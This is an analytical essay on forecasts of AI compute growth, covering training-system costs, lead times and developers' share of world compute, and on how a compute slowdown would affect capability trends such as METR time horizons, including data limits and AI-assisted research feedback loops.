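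growth in a developer's compute = growth in its spending × growth in price-performance

growth in a developer's compute = growth in world compute × growth in its share of world compute

Both hold at the same time, so the tighter of the two limits sets the pace.

### The cost of one training system

Nesov's calculation in *Slowdown After 2028* uses the first equation. It extends the trend from three computers, the last of which was still under construction when he wrote in 2025.

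| Year | Training system | Speed (FLOP per second) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | GPT-4's, about 24,000 A100 chips | 7.2 × 10¹⁸ | |
| 2024 | 100,000 H100 chips | 1.0 × 10²⁰ | $4–5 billion |
| 2026 | OpenAI's Abilene site, 400,000–500,000 Blackwell chips | 1.1 × 10²¹ | $22–28 billion |
| 2028 | Extrapolated | 1.5 × 10²² | $140 billion |
| 2030 | Extrapolated | 1.9 × 10²³ | $770 billion |

From 2022 to 2026, speed rises about 160-fold on Nesov's rounding, or 3.55-fold a year. Cost rises 2.35-fold a year between 2024 and 2026. Over those two years, the price of an H100's worth of computing falls from about $45,000 to $22,000, so each dollar buys 1.42 times as much every year. (The last two rates multiply to 3.3 rather than 3.55 because compute grew a little faster before 2024.)

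Between 2022 and 2028, training systems would grow about 2,000-fold. If spending then stopped rising, only price-performance would be left, and the time needed to repeat that growth would be

years = ln(2,000) / ln(yearly growth)

At 1.4-fold a year, this growth would take about 22 years, so developers would reach in 2050 the compute they would have reached in 2034 at the earlier pace.

The commenter who expected 1.56-fold growth suspected that Nesov was wrong to hold chip designers' profit margins fixed, because they would shrink in a slowdown. Nesov answered that avoidable margins make up at most about 60% of a training system's cost. Removing them would save 2.8 of the 22 years and could happen only once. If chip prices fell before 2029, that would add to the fast growth of the 2020s and make the later slowdown look sharper.

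Nesov conceded that spending would keep rising a little. The largest telecoms projects of the dot-com boom cost $19 billion to $26 billion in today's money, and 25 years later the biggest technology companies could invest about $80 billion a year, three or four times as much. Nesov assumed a similar threefold rise from $140 billion by 2050 and that a training system could cost two years of investment, which gives $840 billion. Spending would then grow nearly 1.1-fold a year and compute about 1.55-fold, and the second 2,000-fold increase would arrive around 2045.

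The $80 billion figure is already out of date, since Amazon invested almost that much in the third quarter of 2026 alone. At Amazon's current yearly rate, investment has risen at least 12-fold since the dot-com boom. But using 12-fold instead of threefold raises the estimate of compute growth after a slowdown only from about 1.5-fold to 1.6-fold a year, because the extra money is spread over 22 years.

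Price-performance matters more. Epoch AI has since measured it by dividing the combined performance of the AI chips sold each quarter by what buyers paid for them. From 2023 to 2025 it improved by 49% a year, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. At that rate, repeating the 2,000-fold growth would take 19 years, or between 15 and 25 years across the interval. Price-performance improved by 6% a year until mid-2024, then by roughly 100% a year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Epoch's measure leaves out the cost of servers and buildings, which Nesov includes.

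Another commenter raised a more serious doubt. Chip sales pay for the research that makes chips better, so if spending on chips stopped growing, research would too, and price-performance might barely improve. Nesov replied that the trend had continued through many changes in what drove it, and that the gains from the 2020s boom had yet to arrive. Neither had much evidence. If price-performance improved by only 20% a year, the second 2,000-fold increase would take more than 40 years.

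The date of the slowdown depends on how fast costs grow before it. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) extrapolated from a larger collection of systems and put the leading machine of 2030 at two million chips, nine gigawatts and $200 billion of hardware, about a quarter of Nesov's $770 billion. Costs would have to grow only 1.7-fold a year from Abilene's level to reach $200 billion in 2030, and at that rate they would not reach $770 billion until 2032.

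### Longer waits between investments

Nesov's calculation assumes that nothing slows compute growth until the money runs out. Epoch AI, in an essay that uses figures up to mid-2025, argues that growth should slow sooner because larger projects take longer. The lead time, which is the delay between deciding to build compute and having models that use it, depends on what has to be built.

| What the developer needs | Its investment in compute | Lead time |
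|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Purchased chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| A new data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A major upgrade to a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

A longer lead time postpones growth but doesn't by itself slow it, since a company could order the next project before finishing the last. It would slow growth if investors waited to see the returns from each project before paying for the next. Epoch AI expects them to do this, scaling up in steps of perhaps tenfold. Investors can't see the returns until the models are on sale, so a longer lead time means a longer wait between steps.

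From the table, Epoch AI concludes that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to lead times. Its example is OpenAI, which has over $15 billion worth of compute that had been growing 2.2-fold a year. If that rate held, OpenAI would have a trillion dollars' worth around 2030. With longer lead times, the date moves to around 2035.

The five-year delay looks too long at first. Going from $15 billion to $1 trillion is 1.8 tenfold increases, which at a year each would add less than two years. Epoch AI gives no formula, only the remark that the delays accumulate, but one assumption comes close to its date. Suppose investors always raise the total 2.2-fold per step, a step takes one year at $15 billion, and steps lengthen by a year for every tenfold increase. The time needed is then

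years = 5.3 × average length of a step

where 5.3 is the number of 2.2-fold steps between the two amounts. The average step lasts 1.9 years, so the journey takes about ten years and ends in late 2035. By then a step takes 2.8 years, and the value of the compute grows only 1.3-fold a year.

Epoch AI also says that lead times might lengthen by "4 months instead of 8 months" per tenfold increase, which doesn't match its main estimate of a year. On the same assumption, eight months would give early 2034 and four months would give mid-2032. The last row of the table, the new factory, may explain the inconsistency. Lead times rise by about two years between $30 million and $30 billion, or eight months per tenfold increase, and including the factory raises the average to a year or more.

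That row is also the easiest to dispute, because a developer doesn't have to wait four years for a factory that TSMC has already started. Epoch AI lists other ways to avoid delays. xAI finished its first Colossus data centre in 122 days, though a project of that size typically takes one to two years. Companies can apply for permits before they have the funding, a government could pay for a crash programme, and robots might one day speed up construction. Investors might also learn to predict a model's earnings from benchmarks instead of waiting for sales. Epoch AI still expects a slowdown, though it says it has little evidence on how much time extra money can save.

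### Room to take chips from other users

The leading developers' compute can grow faster than world compute as long as other users hold most of the chips, because the developers can outbid them. Neither calculation accounts for this. In May 2026, Josh You of Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of the AI compute in operation at the end of 2025. The rest ran recommendation systems, open-weight models, image generators and much else.

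Developers can also grow without new chips by taking over compute from other users. Anthropic did this in 2026 when it agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of the larger Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. But You warns that much of the remaining compute is under long-term contracts, so buying out the other users could be slow and expensive.

If a share s grows at rate d while world compute grows at rate w, then after t years it is

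share = s × (d / w)^t

In You's illustration, the two companies start with 20% of world compute and quadruple their compute every year while world compute triples, so their share grows by a third each year. It passes 40% in two and a half years and 80% in a little under five, around the autumn of 2030.

Epoch AI's AI Chip Users data, published in September, supports the starting point. The estimates for the end of 2025 are 1.74 million H100-equivalents for OpenAI, 1.58 million for Google DeepMind, 1.19 million for Anthropic, 1 million for Meta's AI lab and 0.62 million for SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). You's estimate of the world's working AI compute is about 16 million H100-equivalents, assuming that chips take three months to install. OpenAI and Anthropic together had 18% of that, and all five developers had 38%. If installation takes six months, the shares are 24% and 51%.

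The speeds in the illustration need more correction. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), Anthropic had 209,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024, so its compute grew 5.7-fold in 2025, while OpenAI's grew 4.5-fold. The Anthropic growth figure is uncertain because it comes from comparing an estimate based on reported cloud bills with one based on a rival's memo. World compute is growing more slowly than You assumed. It grew 2.6-fold in the year to November 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips* page.

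| Developers | Share at end of 2025 | Their growth | World growth | Share reaches 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic, You's illustration | 20% | 4-fold | 3-fold | Autumn 2030 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic, newer data | 18% | 4-fold | 2.6-fold | Mid-2029 |
| All five developers | 38% | 4-fold | 3-fold | Mid-2028 |
| All five developers, newer data | 38% | 4-fold | 2.6-fold | Autumn 2027 |

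The dates in the last two rows are probably too early. The five companies can't all quadruple their compute when one of them is renting it to the others, and Google and Meta need many of their chips for advertising and cloud customers. Still, there is less room for growth than OpenAI and Anthropic's combined share would suggest on its own.

Once that room is gone, the developers' compute can grow only as fast as the world's, and somebody has to pay for all of the growth. If a dollar buys 1.49 times as much compute each year, spending must grow by 4 / 1.49, or 2.7-fold a year, for compute to keep quadrupling. Even if price-performance nearly doubled every year, as it did between 2024 and 2025, spending would have to rise 2.1-fold. At 2.7-fold a year, You's figure of $1 trillion in 2027 would become $2.7 trillion in 2028, $7.2 trillion in 2029 and $19 trillion in 2030. A trillion dollars is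 almost 1% of what the world produces in a year, and $19 trillion is close to a fifth, which is why You thinks such growth would take an economic transformation.

The same arithmetic accounts for the present pace. The big cloud companies have been raising their capital expenditure by about 70% a year. With price-performance improving 1.49-fold a year, that gives growth in computing power of about 2.5-fold (1.7 × 1.49). Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* gives the same figure for yearly growth in the computing power of newly sold chips, down from about sixfold in 2023. If the companies' spending rises by 37% in 2027, to $1 trillion, the same improvement in price-performance gives growth of only about twofold.

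It is unclear whether growth is still slowing. Epoch AI finds some evidence of a further slowdown since 2024, but the evidence isn't statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin. However, the total computing power of the Google chips that Broadcom shipped doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026.

Counts of FLOP may also understate what the new chips can do. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year when compute grew 2.6-fold, based on an index that includes memory and the connections between chips. If so, a developer could serve the same customers with fewer of its H100-equivalents and use the rest for research.

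### The projections against the data centres of 2026

Nesov's forecast for Abilene was good. His 400,000 to 500,000 chips equal 1 million to 1.25 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI counted 250,000 H100-equivalents at the site in December 2025 and 510,000 the following May, and projected 1 million for the start of November 2026. Colossus 2 had overtaken it by then, with an estimated 1.5 million. The record for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. That is 3.3-fold growth a year, close to Nesov's trend.

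Nesov's estimate of $22 billion to $28 billion for Abilene looks too low. Epoch AI puts the capital cost of Amazon's New Carlisle site, which Anthropic uses, at $35 billion for 1.1 gigawatts. At that price per gigawatt, Abilene's planned 1.2 gigawatts would cost $38 billion. At the $45 billion per gigawatt of Anthropic's later project, they would cost $54 billion. If costs start from these higher figures and grow 2.35-fold a year, developers would reach any given spending limit six to eleven months sooner.

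Budgets have also turned out larger than Nesov expected. Amazon's cloud division invested about $51 billion in the third quarter of 2026, so two years at that rate would pay for a $409 billion system. Costs reach that level in 2029 on his trend, or in 2028 if the trend starts from the $54 billion figure. A budget nearly three times his $140 billion delays the limit by about a year at most.

The site plans for 2028 already fall short of Nesov's trend, under which the leading system would have the computing power of about 15 million H100s. The largest site in Epoch AI's data for that period, Meta's Hyperion in Louisiana, should have the equivalent of 3.7 million in January 2028. An increase from 1.5 million to 3.7 million in 14 months is 2.2-fold growth a year. Gigawatt-scale sites take about two years to build, so work on a much larger one due by the end of 2028 ought to have started by now.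 In 2025, Nesov doubted that five-gigawatt sites for a single company would appear before 2029.

Some larger plans are not in that table. Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*, reports on a campus that would hold about 12 million H100-equivalents if OpenAI filled it with Nvidia's GB200 chips. At $45 billion per gigawatt, it would cost $450 billion. However, builders open campuses of this size in phases, and OpenAI would need several years of rising revenue to fill it. Developers can train one model across several sites, so a shortage of giant campuses wouldn't strictly cap the size of a training run.

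Evidence since mid-2025 fits the lead-time argument less well. OpenAI's compute bill rose from $6.8 billion in 2024 to $16.3 billion in 2025, and the company has committed to about $50 billion for 2026. Its annual spending growth has therefore risen from 2.4-fold to threefold, whereas the argument implied that it would fall below 2.2-fold. Epoch AI's essay also cited Hyperion as a four-to-five-year project that would finish in late 2029 or 2030, but it is now projected to finish about two years earlier.

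Lenders also committed nearly $50 billion to Anthropic's chips and data centres before most of the revenue existed, the kind of step that investors in the essay were supposed to avoid. OpenAI internally forecasts a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12 gigawatts by the end of the year, and capacity keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, OpenAI would have a trillion dollars' worth by the autumn of 2028, at $45 billion per gigawatt.

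Part of that difference comes from the essay's starting value of $15 billion. At the same price, the 1.9 gigawatts that OpenAI used at the end of 2025 would have cost about $85 billion. A company whose costs are twice its revenue also may not build everything it forecasts. Developers have so far got around the delays by ordering early and renting what others had already built. Both methods become harder when lenders are more cautious and other users have few chips left to give up.

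World compute is close to what an older forecast expected. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* expected 100 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027, with chips improving 1.35-fold a year and production growing 1.65-fold. Growth of 2.6-fold a year from the 20 million sold by the end of 2025 would give about 135 million by then. Spending is also close to forecast. In June, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* page projected that the combined capital expenditure of five large cloud companies would overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026, and free cash flow was negative at Amazon, Alphabet and Meta that quarter.

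### When growth slows, and to what rate

| Calculation | What it follows | When growth slows | Yearly growth afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nesov | The largest training system | 2028 to 2030 | 1.4-fold to 1.55-fold |
| Lead times | The dollar value of one developer's compute | Gradually, from 2025 | 1.3-fold by about 2035, before price-performance |
| Share of world compute | The leading developers together | 2027 to 2030 | The same as world compute |

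The dates cluster around the end of the decade, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the three forecasts were independent. All three use much the same spending figures and assume that AI doesn't transform the economy first. The lead-time date of 2035 is consistent with the others because it marks when one developer reaches a trillion dollars of compute, not when its growth slows. If price-performance improves 1.4-fold to 1.5-fold a year, spending growth of 1.3-fold a year would still raise compute 1.8-fold to 2-fold a year.

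The larger disagreement is about the growth rate after the slowdown. Nesov estimates 1.4-fold growth a year if the industry stops raising its budgets. The commenter derives 1.56-fold from chip production, and Nesov gets almost the same rate if budgets grow slowly over decades. If buyers keep paying and AI's share of wafers reaches its ceiling, chip supply allows roughly 1.7-fold. These rates look similar over a single year, but the gap between them compounds quickly.

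| What happens to spending and chips | Yearly growth | Growth over five years |
|---|---|---|
| Spending stays flat | 1.4-fold | 5-fold |
| Spending rises slowly | 1.56-fold | 9-fold |
| Chip factories set the pace | 1.7-fold | 14-fold |
| Spending rises 37% a year and supply keeps up | 2-fold | 32-fold |
| The recent pace continues | 4-fold | 1,000-fold |

For the years just after 2029, the growth rates in the middle rows are the most likely if AI revenue keeps growing but doesn't transform the economy. Compute growth would fall to 1.4-fold only if revenue stalled, and even then existing contracts would keep chips arriving for a while. Growth of 2-fold would require both customer spending and chip production to exceed the earlier estimates.

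Training runs could keep growing after developers' total compute stops growing. In its lead-time essay, Epoch AI expected that developers could sustain fivefold yearly growth in training compute for another year or two by giving training a larger share of their compute. OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and serving customers in 2025, and most of its research compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. A developer can therefore make its largest run several times bigger without buying more chips, but it can do this only once, and doing so leaves less compute for either the customers who pay for the chips or the experiments that produce better algorithms.

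## How slower compute growth would slow capabilities

If compute growth falls from about fourfold a year to between 1.4-fold and 2-fold, AI will improve more slowly, but how much more slowly depends on what the compute was doing. It pays for larger training runs and also for the experiments that lead to better algorithms. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, combine both effects in one rule: METR's time horizon grows in proportion to compute. If the growth rate of compute halves, so does the growth rate of the horizon. (These rates are logarithmic. Twofold yearly growth is half of fourfold growth, because it takes two years to achieve what fourfold growth achieves in one.)

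### From compute to time horizons

The model treats better algorithms as a substitute for training compute:

Y = F(A × C)

Y is the time horizon, C is training compute, A is algorithmic efficiency, and F is whatever function connects them. If a new method lets a developer reach the same result with half the compute, A has doubled, and the effect on the horizon is the same as doubling C. The growth rates are therefore related by

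growth of Y = γ × (growth of C + growth of A)

where γ is the percentage by which the horizon rises when training compute rises by 1%.

Algorithmic efficiency improves through experiments, which use an amount of compute E:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

λ sets how much extra experiments help, and β sets how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Dividing both sides by A shows that the growth rate of A is proportional to E^λ / A^β. This stays constant only if the top and bottom grow equally fast, so over time

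growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of E

If training and experiments each keep a constant share of a developer's research compute, C and E grow at the same rate g, and

growth of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × g

Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at 0.454 and take a value of 0.95 for λ/β from earlier work on OpenAI. With these values, doubling training compute alone would lengthen the horizon by 37%. Doubling all research compute would lengthen it by about 85% once the experiments had produced better algorithms. Because almost half of compute's effect comes through algorithms, the model predicts a sharper slowdown than a model in which algorithms improve at a fixed pace regardless of chip supply.

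For a new rate of compute growth, the doubling time of the horizon becomes

new doubling time = old doubling time × ln(old compute growth) / ln(new compute growth)

METR's long-run trend was for time horizons to double every seven months, but it estimates a doubling time of 131 days, or 4.3 months, for models since 2023. The table uses each doubling time as a baseline for fourfold compute growth. It also scales down the Epoch Capabilities Index's recent gain of 14 points a year.

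| Yearly compute growth | Doubling time, from 7 months | Doubling time, from 4.3 months | Index points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | 7 months | 4.3 months | 14 |
| 2-fold | 14 months | 9 months | 7 |
| 1.7-fold | 18 months | 11 months | 5.4 |
| 1.56-fold | 22 months | 13 months | 4.5 |
| 1.4-fold | 29 months | 18 months | 3.4 |

Even in the bottom row, horizons keep doubling every 1.5 to 2.5 years. A model with strict proportionality predicts a pronounced slowdown rather than a plateau, unless compute stops growing.

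The further away an ability is when the slowdown begins, the longer the delay. Suppose the horizon is 20 hours when compute growth drops from fourfold to twofold, and each doubling of the horizon then takes 14 months instead of seven. A one-month horizon, about 160 working hours, is three doublings away, so it arrives after 42 months instead of 21. A one-year horizon, about 2,000 working hours, is 6.6 doublings away and arrives nearly four years late.

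### The forecast from OpenAI's spending plans

Whitfill and colleagues applied the rule to OpenAI's forecast of its compute spending up to 2030, which the press reported in September 2025. They assumed that the amount of compute a dollar buys would keep growing at its 2018–2025 rate. On this assumption, OpenAI's compute grows at about its historical pace until 2028 and more slowly afterwards. For the years after 2030, they assumed that growth would continue at the 2029–2030 rate.

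On that path, AI reaches one-month tasks at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029, a four-year delay. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. It is longer because the 80% horizon is shorter, so more of its doublings fall in the slow period. GPT-5's horizons, 137 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, were about two and a half doublings apart. If those doublings account for the extra three years of delay, each one takes nearly two years in the slow period.

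Both sets of dates are outdated because OpenAI has since raised its spending plans. If OpenAI had twice the planned research compute by 2028, every later milestone in the model would come 19 months earlier, which is how long compute takes to double at 1.56-fold annual growth. But if the extra spending brings OpenAI to the limit of what it can afford sooner, the slowdown would also start sooner.

The starting point has also changed. On METR's current task suite, GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 3.5 hours in August 2025. If the time horizon had doubled every seven months from there, the leading model would have reached 16 hours in November 2026, but Claude Mythos Preview had reached at least that by spring 2026.

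### A check on two families of models

Testing the link between training compute and the horizon requires models that differ in compute but share the same algorithms. Whitfill and colleagues used Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, which both come in several sizes. They inferred most of the horizons from benchmark scores, because METR's tasks had been run only on the Llama models, and less carefully than usual.

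If γ is constant, a plot of the horizon against compute on logarithmic scales should be a straight line with the same slope for every family and benchmark. Across 30 data points, one shared slope explained about 91% of the variation that remained after each family and benchmark was given its own starting level (R² = 0.906).

But the line bent downwards for the largest models. Meta had trained all the Llama models on the same body of text, so the larger ones had less text than was ideal for their size. Whitfill and colleagues replaced each model's compute with the smaller amount that would have given the same prediction error with an ideal amount of text, which raised the R² to 0.949.

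Some of the bend remained, and a curve that allowed diminishing returns fitted even better, at 0.972. With that curve, the forecast delay in reaching one-week tasks at 50% reliability grows from two years to seven. Whitfill and colleagues therefore describe their main delay estimates as a lower bound if returns do diminish.

The check doesn't test whether algorithmic progress depends on experimental compute, which the forecast also assumes. This is the more doubtful half of the model. The evidence for it is mostly that compute and horizons both grew steadily from 2019 to 2025, but so did many other things at AI companies, including staff and revenue, and the trends alone cannot separate their effects.

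Whitfill and colleagues used horizons and training compute to estimate algorithmic progress at 3.5-fold a year. This is mildly reassuring because it is close to the 3.7-fold that the model implies when compute quadruples. However, the 95% interval runs from 1.9-fold to 37-fold, so a very different model could also fit the estimate.

### Faster doublings without faster compute

Strict proportionality fits the period since 2024 poorly. For the horizon doubling time to fall from seven months to 131 days, compute growth would have had to rise from fourfold to about 9.5-fold a year. Neither OpenAI's compute nor Anthropic's grew nearly that fast. *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* estimates that horizons have recently grown about tenfold a year, compared with 3.3-fold on the old trend, which makes the mismatch larger.

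Some other source of progress must have appeared, and the effect of slower compute growth depends on which one. If it was a temporary burst from moving compute into reinforcement learning, horizons would return to roughly their old relationship with compute, from a higher starting point, and the model's prediction about slower compute growth would still apply. If AI has begun to speed up its own development, that relationship has changed. The uneven difficulty of METR's tasks may also contribute.

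The left and right halves of the doubling-time table reflect this uncertainty. The 4.3-month column assumes that the extra progress shrinks in proportion when compute growth slows, which would be wrong if the burst was temporary.

### Why the slowdown would show late

Whitfill and colleagues assume that compute affects models immediately, though they acknowledge that there must be some delay. A commenter on *Slowdown After 2028* suggests that if compute growth slows greatly by 2029, progress will not be obviously slower until about 2031 or 2032.

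Models trained on a much larger cluster of chips can appear well after the chips do, partly because the developer has to make the machines work together, find enough data, and avoid mistakes that ruin a costly run. Companies that have stopped expanding can also use their existing chips and staff better, since they spend less effort on the next expansion.

Algorithmic progress has its own momentum, because researchers don't run out of good experiments on the day their compute stops growing. In the model's equation, if E stops growing, the pace of algorithmic progress falls to half after

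years to halve = 1 / (β × growth of A)

If A grows 3.5-fold a year, its logarithmic growth rate is about 1.25 a year. With β equal to 1, the pace would halve in about ten months. The commenter guessed, with low confidence, that it would take two to three years to halve if compute growth and hiring stopped completely, which corresponds to a β between roughly 0.27 and 0.4. The next halving would take twice as long as the one before, so progress would slow gradually even after a sudden stop.

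The capability trend therefore reflects a slowdown in compute growth only after a delay. If compute growth slows in 2029 and capabilities are still improving at the usual rate in 2030, that will be weak evidence that compute no longer matters.

### Running out of text

Extra compute may also become less useful, because larger training runs need more text. The compute for a training run is roughly six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) times the number of tokens. If the best ratio is r tokens per parameter, then

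tokens needed = √(compute × r / 6)

Older estimates put r at about 20 to 40. Nesov argues that it is now far higher because developers use mixture-of-experts models, which activate only some of their parameters for each token. These models get better results from the same compute, but they need more text for each active parameter. He estimates 240 tokens per active parameter for a model that activates one in 32 of its parameters.

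At that ratio, a 2026 model trained with 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP would need 400 trillion tokens, and a 2028 model trained with 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP would need 1,400 trillion. Common Crawl, an archive of web pages, held about 240 trillion tokens before 2023, and much of that was junk. Two developers that disclosed their training set sizes in 2025 had used 36 trillion and 40 trillion tokens.

Developers can train on good text more than once. One study that Nesov cites found that training on a dataset five times was nearly as good as having five times as much text, and that up to 15 repetitions still helped. Five passes over 40 trillion tokens would provide half of what the 2026 model needs. The 2028 model would need 14 passes over 100 trillion tokens, and by the 14th pass each additional one adds little.

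The Llama models grew while the amount of training text did not. Their horizons kept rising, but each doubling of compute added less. A wider shortage of text would likewise reduce the return on compute without stopping progress.

Commenters on the essay disagree about how serious this is. The repetition study used datasets of under a trillion tokens, and one commenter suspects that much larger ones are already repetitive. Ten thousand descriptions of different churches may teach a model little more than a few hundred would. Others answer that rare facts and ideas appear often enough to learn only in an enormous collection, so more text keeps helping.

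Models can also write their own training text. A commenter describes a cycle in which reinforcement learning makes a model more reliable, the improved model writes solutions, and developers train a new base model on those solutions. The cycle is most promising in mathematics and code, where a computer can discard wrong solutions, so relying on it might narrow progress.

Slower compute growth would ease the shortage of training text. The text a model needs grows only as the square root of compute, so if compute grows 1.56-fold a year, the text needed grows by 25% a year. The rapid compute growth of the 2020s puts much more pressure on the supply. Yet the Capabilities Index was still rising at its usual pace in autumn 2026, when the pressure should have begun according to Nesov's figures.

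### When AI does the research

The main objection to the compute-to-horizon model is that AI could take over improving AI. A better model would find better algorithms, which would produce a still better model, and this software feedback loop might sustain progress without faster growth in chips. In Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought thinks only a few dozen people now produce the most important advances, and he imagines a company running thousands or millions of automated researchers. The article cites interview-based estimates that progress could become two to 20 times as fast.

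Whitfill and colleagues assume that better researchers, human or artificial, cannot make up for missing compute. Their equation for algorithmic progress includes compute for experiments but not research labour. They say the model holds only if compute is the real bottleneck or, failing that, until a feedback loop of AI improving AI research takes hold.

An appendix adds human researchers to the model, giving labour a weight of 0.67 and experiments a weight of 0.33. OpenAI's staff has grown about 1.6-fold a year. Halving compute growth then cuts horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. Although labour has the larger weight, including it changes the result little because staff grows slowly.

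AI labour could grow much faster. With the same weights, if compute growth fell from fourfold to 1.56-fold a year, the combined research labour of people and AI would have to grow about 11-fold a year to keep horizons growing at the old rate. Even this assumes that labour can always replace experiments at the same rate. If researchers need large test runs to tell which ideas work, no amount of labour would be enough.

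Naam, in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, finds steeply diminishing returns from running more copies of a model to add labour. More agents get through many problems faster, but their ability to solve harder problems improves little and may stop improving. He warns that few experiments have tested this so far. The copies also need chips, and the supply of chips would be growing more slowly.

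### A model in which progress survives flat compute

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, makes the opposite assumption about AI's role in research. The paper studies how long two countries could keep an agreement to pause AI development, and its equation for progress is

dF/dt = θ × e^(ρF) × (xK)^ε

F measures capability. It is 0 when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and 1 when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. K is a developer's total compute, x is the share that goes to research, and θ sets the overall speed. The exponent ε is 0.5, so four times as much research compute doubles the pace. The term e^(ρF) represents research becoming more productive as AI improves.

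If compute stops growing, K is constant but F still rises, and each gain makes the next one faster. With Gan's ρ, research is ten times as fast at F = 1 as at F = 0. If compute doubles every six months, F takes 18 months to go from 0 to 1. If compute is frozen at its starting level, the same equation gives about 32 months, with less than eight of those spent on the second half of the range.

In Whitfill and colleagues' model, by contrast, flat compute makes algorithmic progress slower every year. The two equations differ on whether research gets easier or harder as AI improves. Gan's equation has no term for ideas becoming harder to find, or at least Gan assumes that better AI always outweighs this effect.

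Gan did not estimate that effect from data. Gan took the 18 months from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, and assumed the tenfold gain in productivity. The paper calls its baseline a scenario. That scenario begins after AI has automated machine-learning engineering, so it cannot rule out an earlier plateau. The paper is useful here because it shows that one assumption can completely change the answer.

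### How strong the loop is

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, put both possibilities into one framework. They measure each link as an elasticity, the percentage change in one thing when another rises by 1%. The total strength S of the feedback is

S = a + b × c

where a is the effect of existing algorithms on the discovery of new ones, b is the effect of AI capability on that discovery, and c is the effect of algorithms on capability. The product b × c is the loop through AI. If S is above one, progress speeds up even when compute and human labour stay fixed. If it is below one, progress under those conditions gradually slows.

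S reaches one if each extra point on the Capabilities Index makes AI research at least 15% more productive. Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate, from engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, that each point has raised productivity by 9% since coding agents appeared. At 14 points a year, a 9% gain per point multiplies productivity by about 3.3 each year, and a 15% gain multiplies it by about seven. By these estimates, the loop was too weak to sustain itself but had been getting stronger, and Cunningham and colleagues do not rule out that it will cross the threshold soon.

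Feedback from AI helping with AI research could soften a slowdown even if S stays below the threshold of one. Whitfill and colleagues' equation leaves out this feedback, so its S is 1 − β. Including it raises S and so lowers the effective β. If AI help closes 60% of the gap between S and one, the effective β falls to 40% of its former value. The rate of algorithmic progress would then take 2.5 times as long to fall after compute stopped growing, for instance about two years to halve instead of ten months.

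With S below one and compute the main outside input, capability growth would still be proportional to compute growth in the long run, so halving compute growth would eventually halve capability growth. AI help would make progress faster at every rate of compute growth, but progress would still depend on chips.

Cunningham and colleagues also list ways the loop could weaken. AI might speed up coding while people still have to choose what to investigate. Training, experiments and running AI researchers all need compute, and data might run short. AI could also become excellent at improving its scores on research benchmarks without getting much better at other work, in which case the loop would speed up only narrow progress.

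Ramez Naam is more sceptical. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, he estimates that the loop would have to be five to ten times as strong to sustain itself, whereas the figures of 9% and 15% imply that it would have to be less than twice as strong. If his multiple applies to the loop through AI, the fade would last only 11% to 25% longer than without AI help. He points to OpenAI's records, in which models completed without human intervention only 86% of research tasks shorter than 15 minutes. Anthropic's chart of its own research showed AI collaborating on or leading more than 90% of tasks, but completing none autonomously.

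The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas also conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, according to *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* The essay also gives Dwarkesh Patel's reply that AI research resembles mathematics, where AI went from failing at addition to solving a famous open problem within a few years. But many ideas in AI research, unlike proofs, can't be checked without a cluster of chips.

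### What developers' own measurements show

The best evidence that AI already speeds up AI research comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic. METR found that the pace of progress there had increased 1.9-fold on Anthropic's version of the Capabilities Index, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR as confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. According to Infobae, METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up but called that number very uncertain. If that guess is right, AI increased the pace by about 0.7 times the old rate, and other causes increased it by about 0.2 times.

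This counts against strict proportionality, because progress nearly doubled while growth in training compute did not. But compute for experiments, which drives algorithmic progress in Whitfill and colleagues' model, may have grown faster.

The estimate also depends on which models METR counts. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 across different analyses, and only 1.4 when METR included every developer's models. METR suggested that Anthropic's models might be less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models, or that Anthropic's older scores might have been too low, in which case part of the apparent speed-up didn't happen.

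Employees' own estimates are much higher but much less useful. In informal polls, Anthropic staff said the latest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, twice the figure for a model a few months earlier. METR gave these answers little weight, partly because one person's faster work need not speed up the whole company. In its May review of an earlier Anthropic survey, METR (2026) had criticised the small sample, the framing of the questions and people's poor record at judging such gains. Cunningham and colleagues' 9% figure also relies on reported productivity, so if engineers overstate how much AI helps, the loop is weaker than that figure implies.

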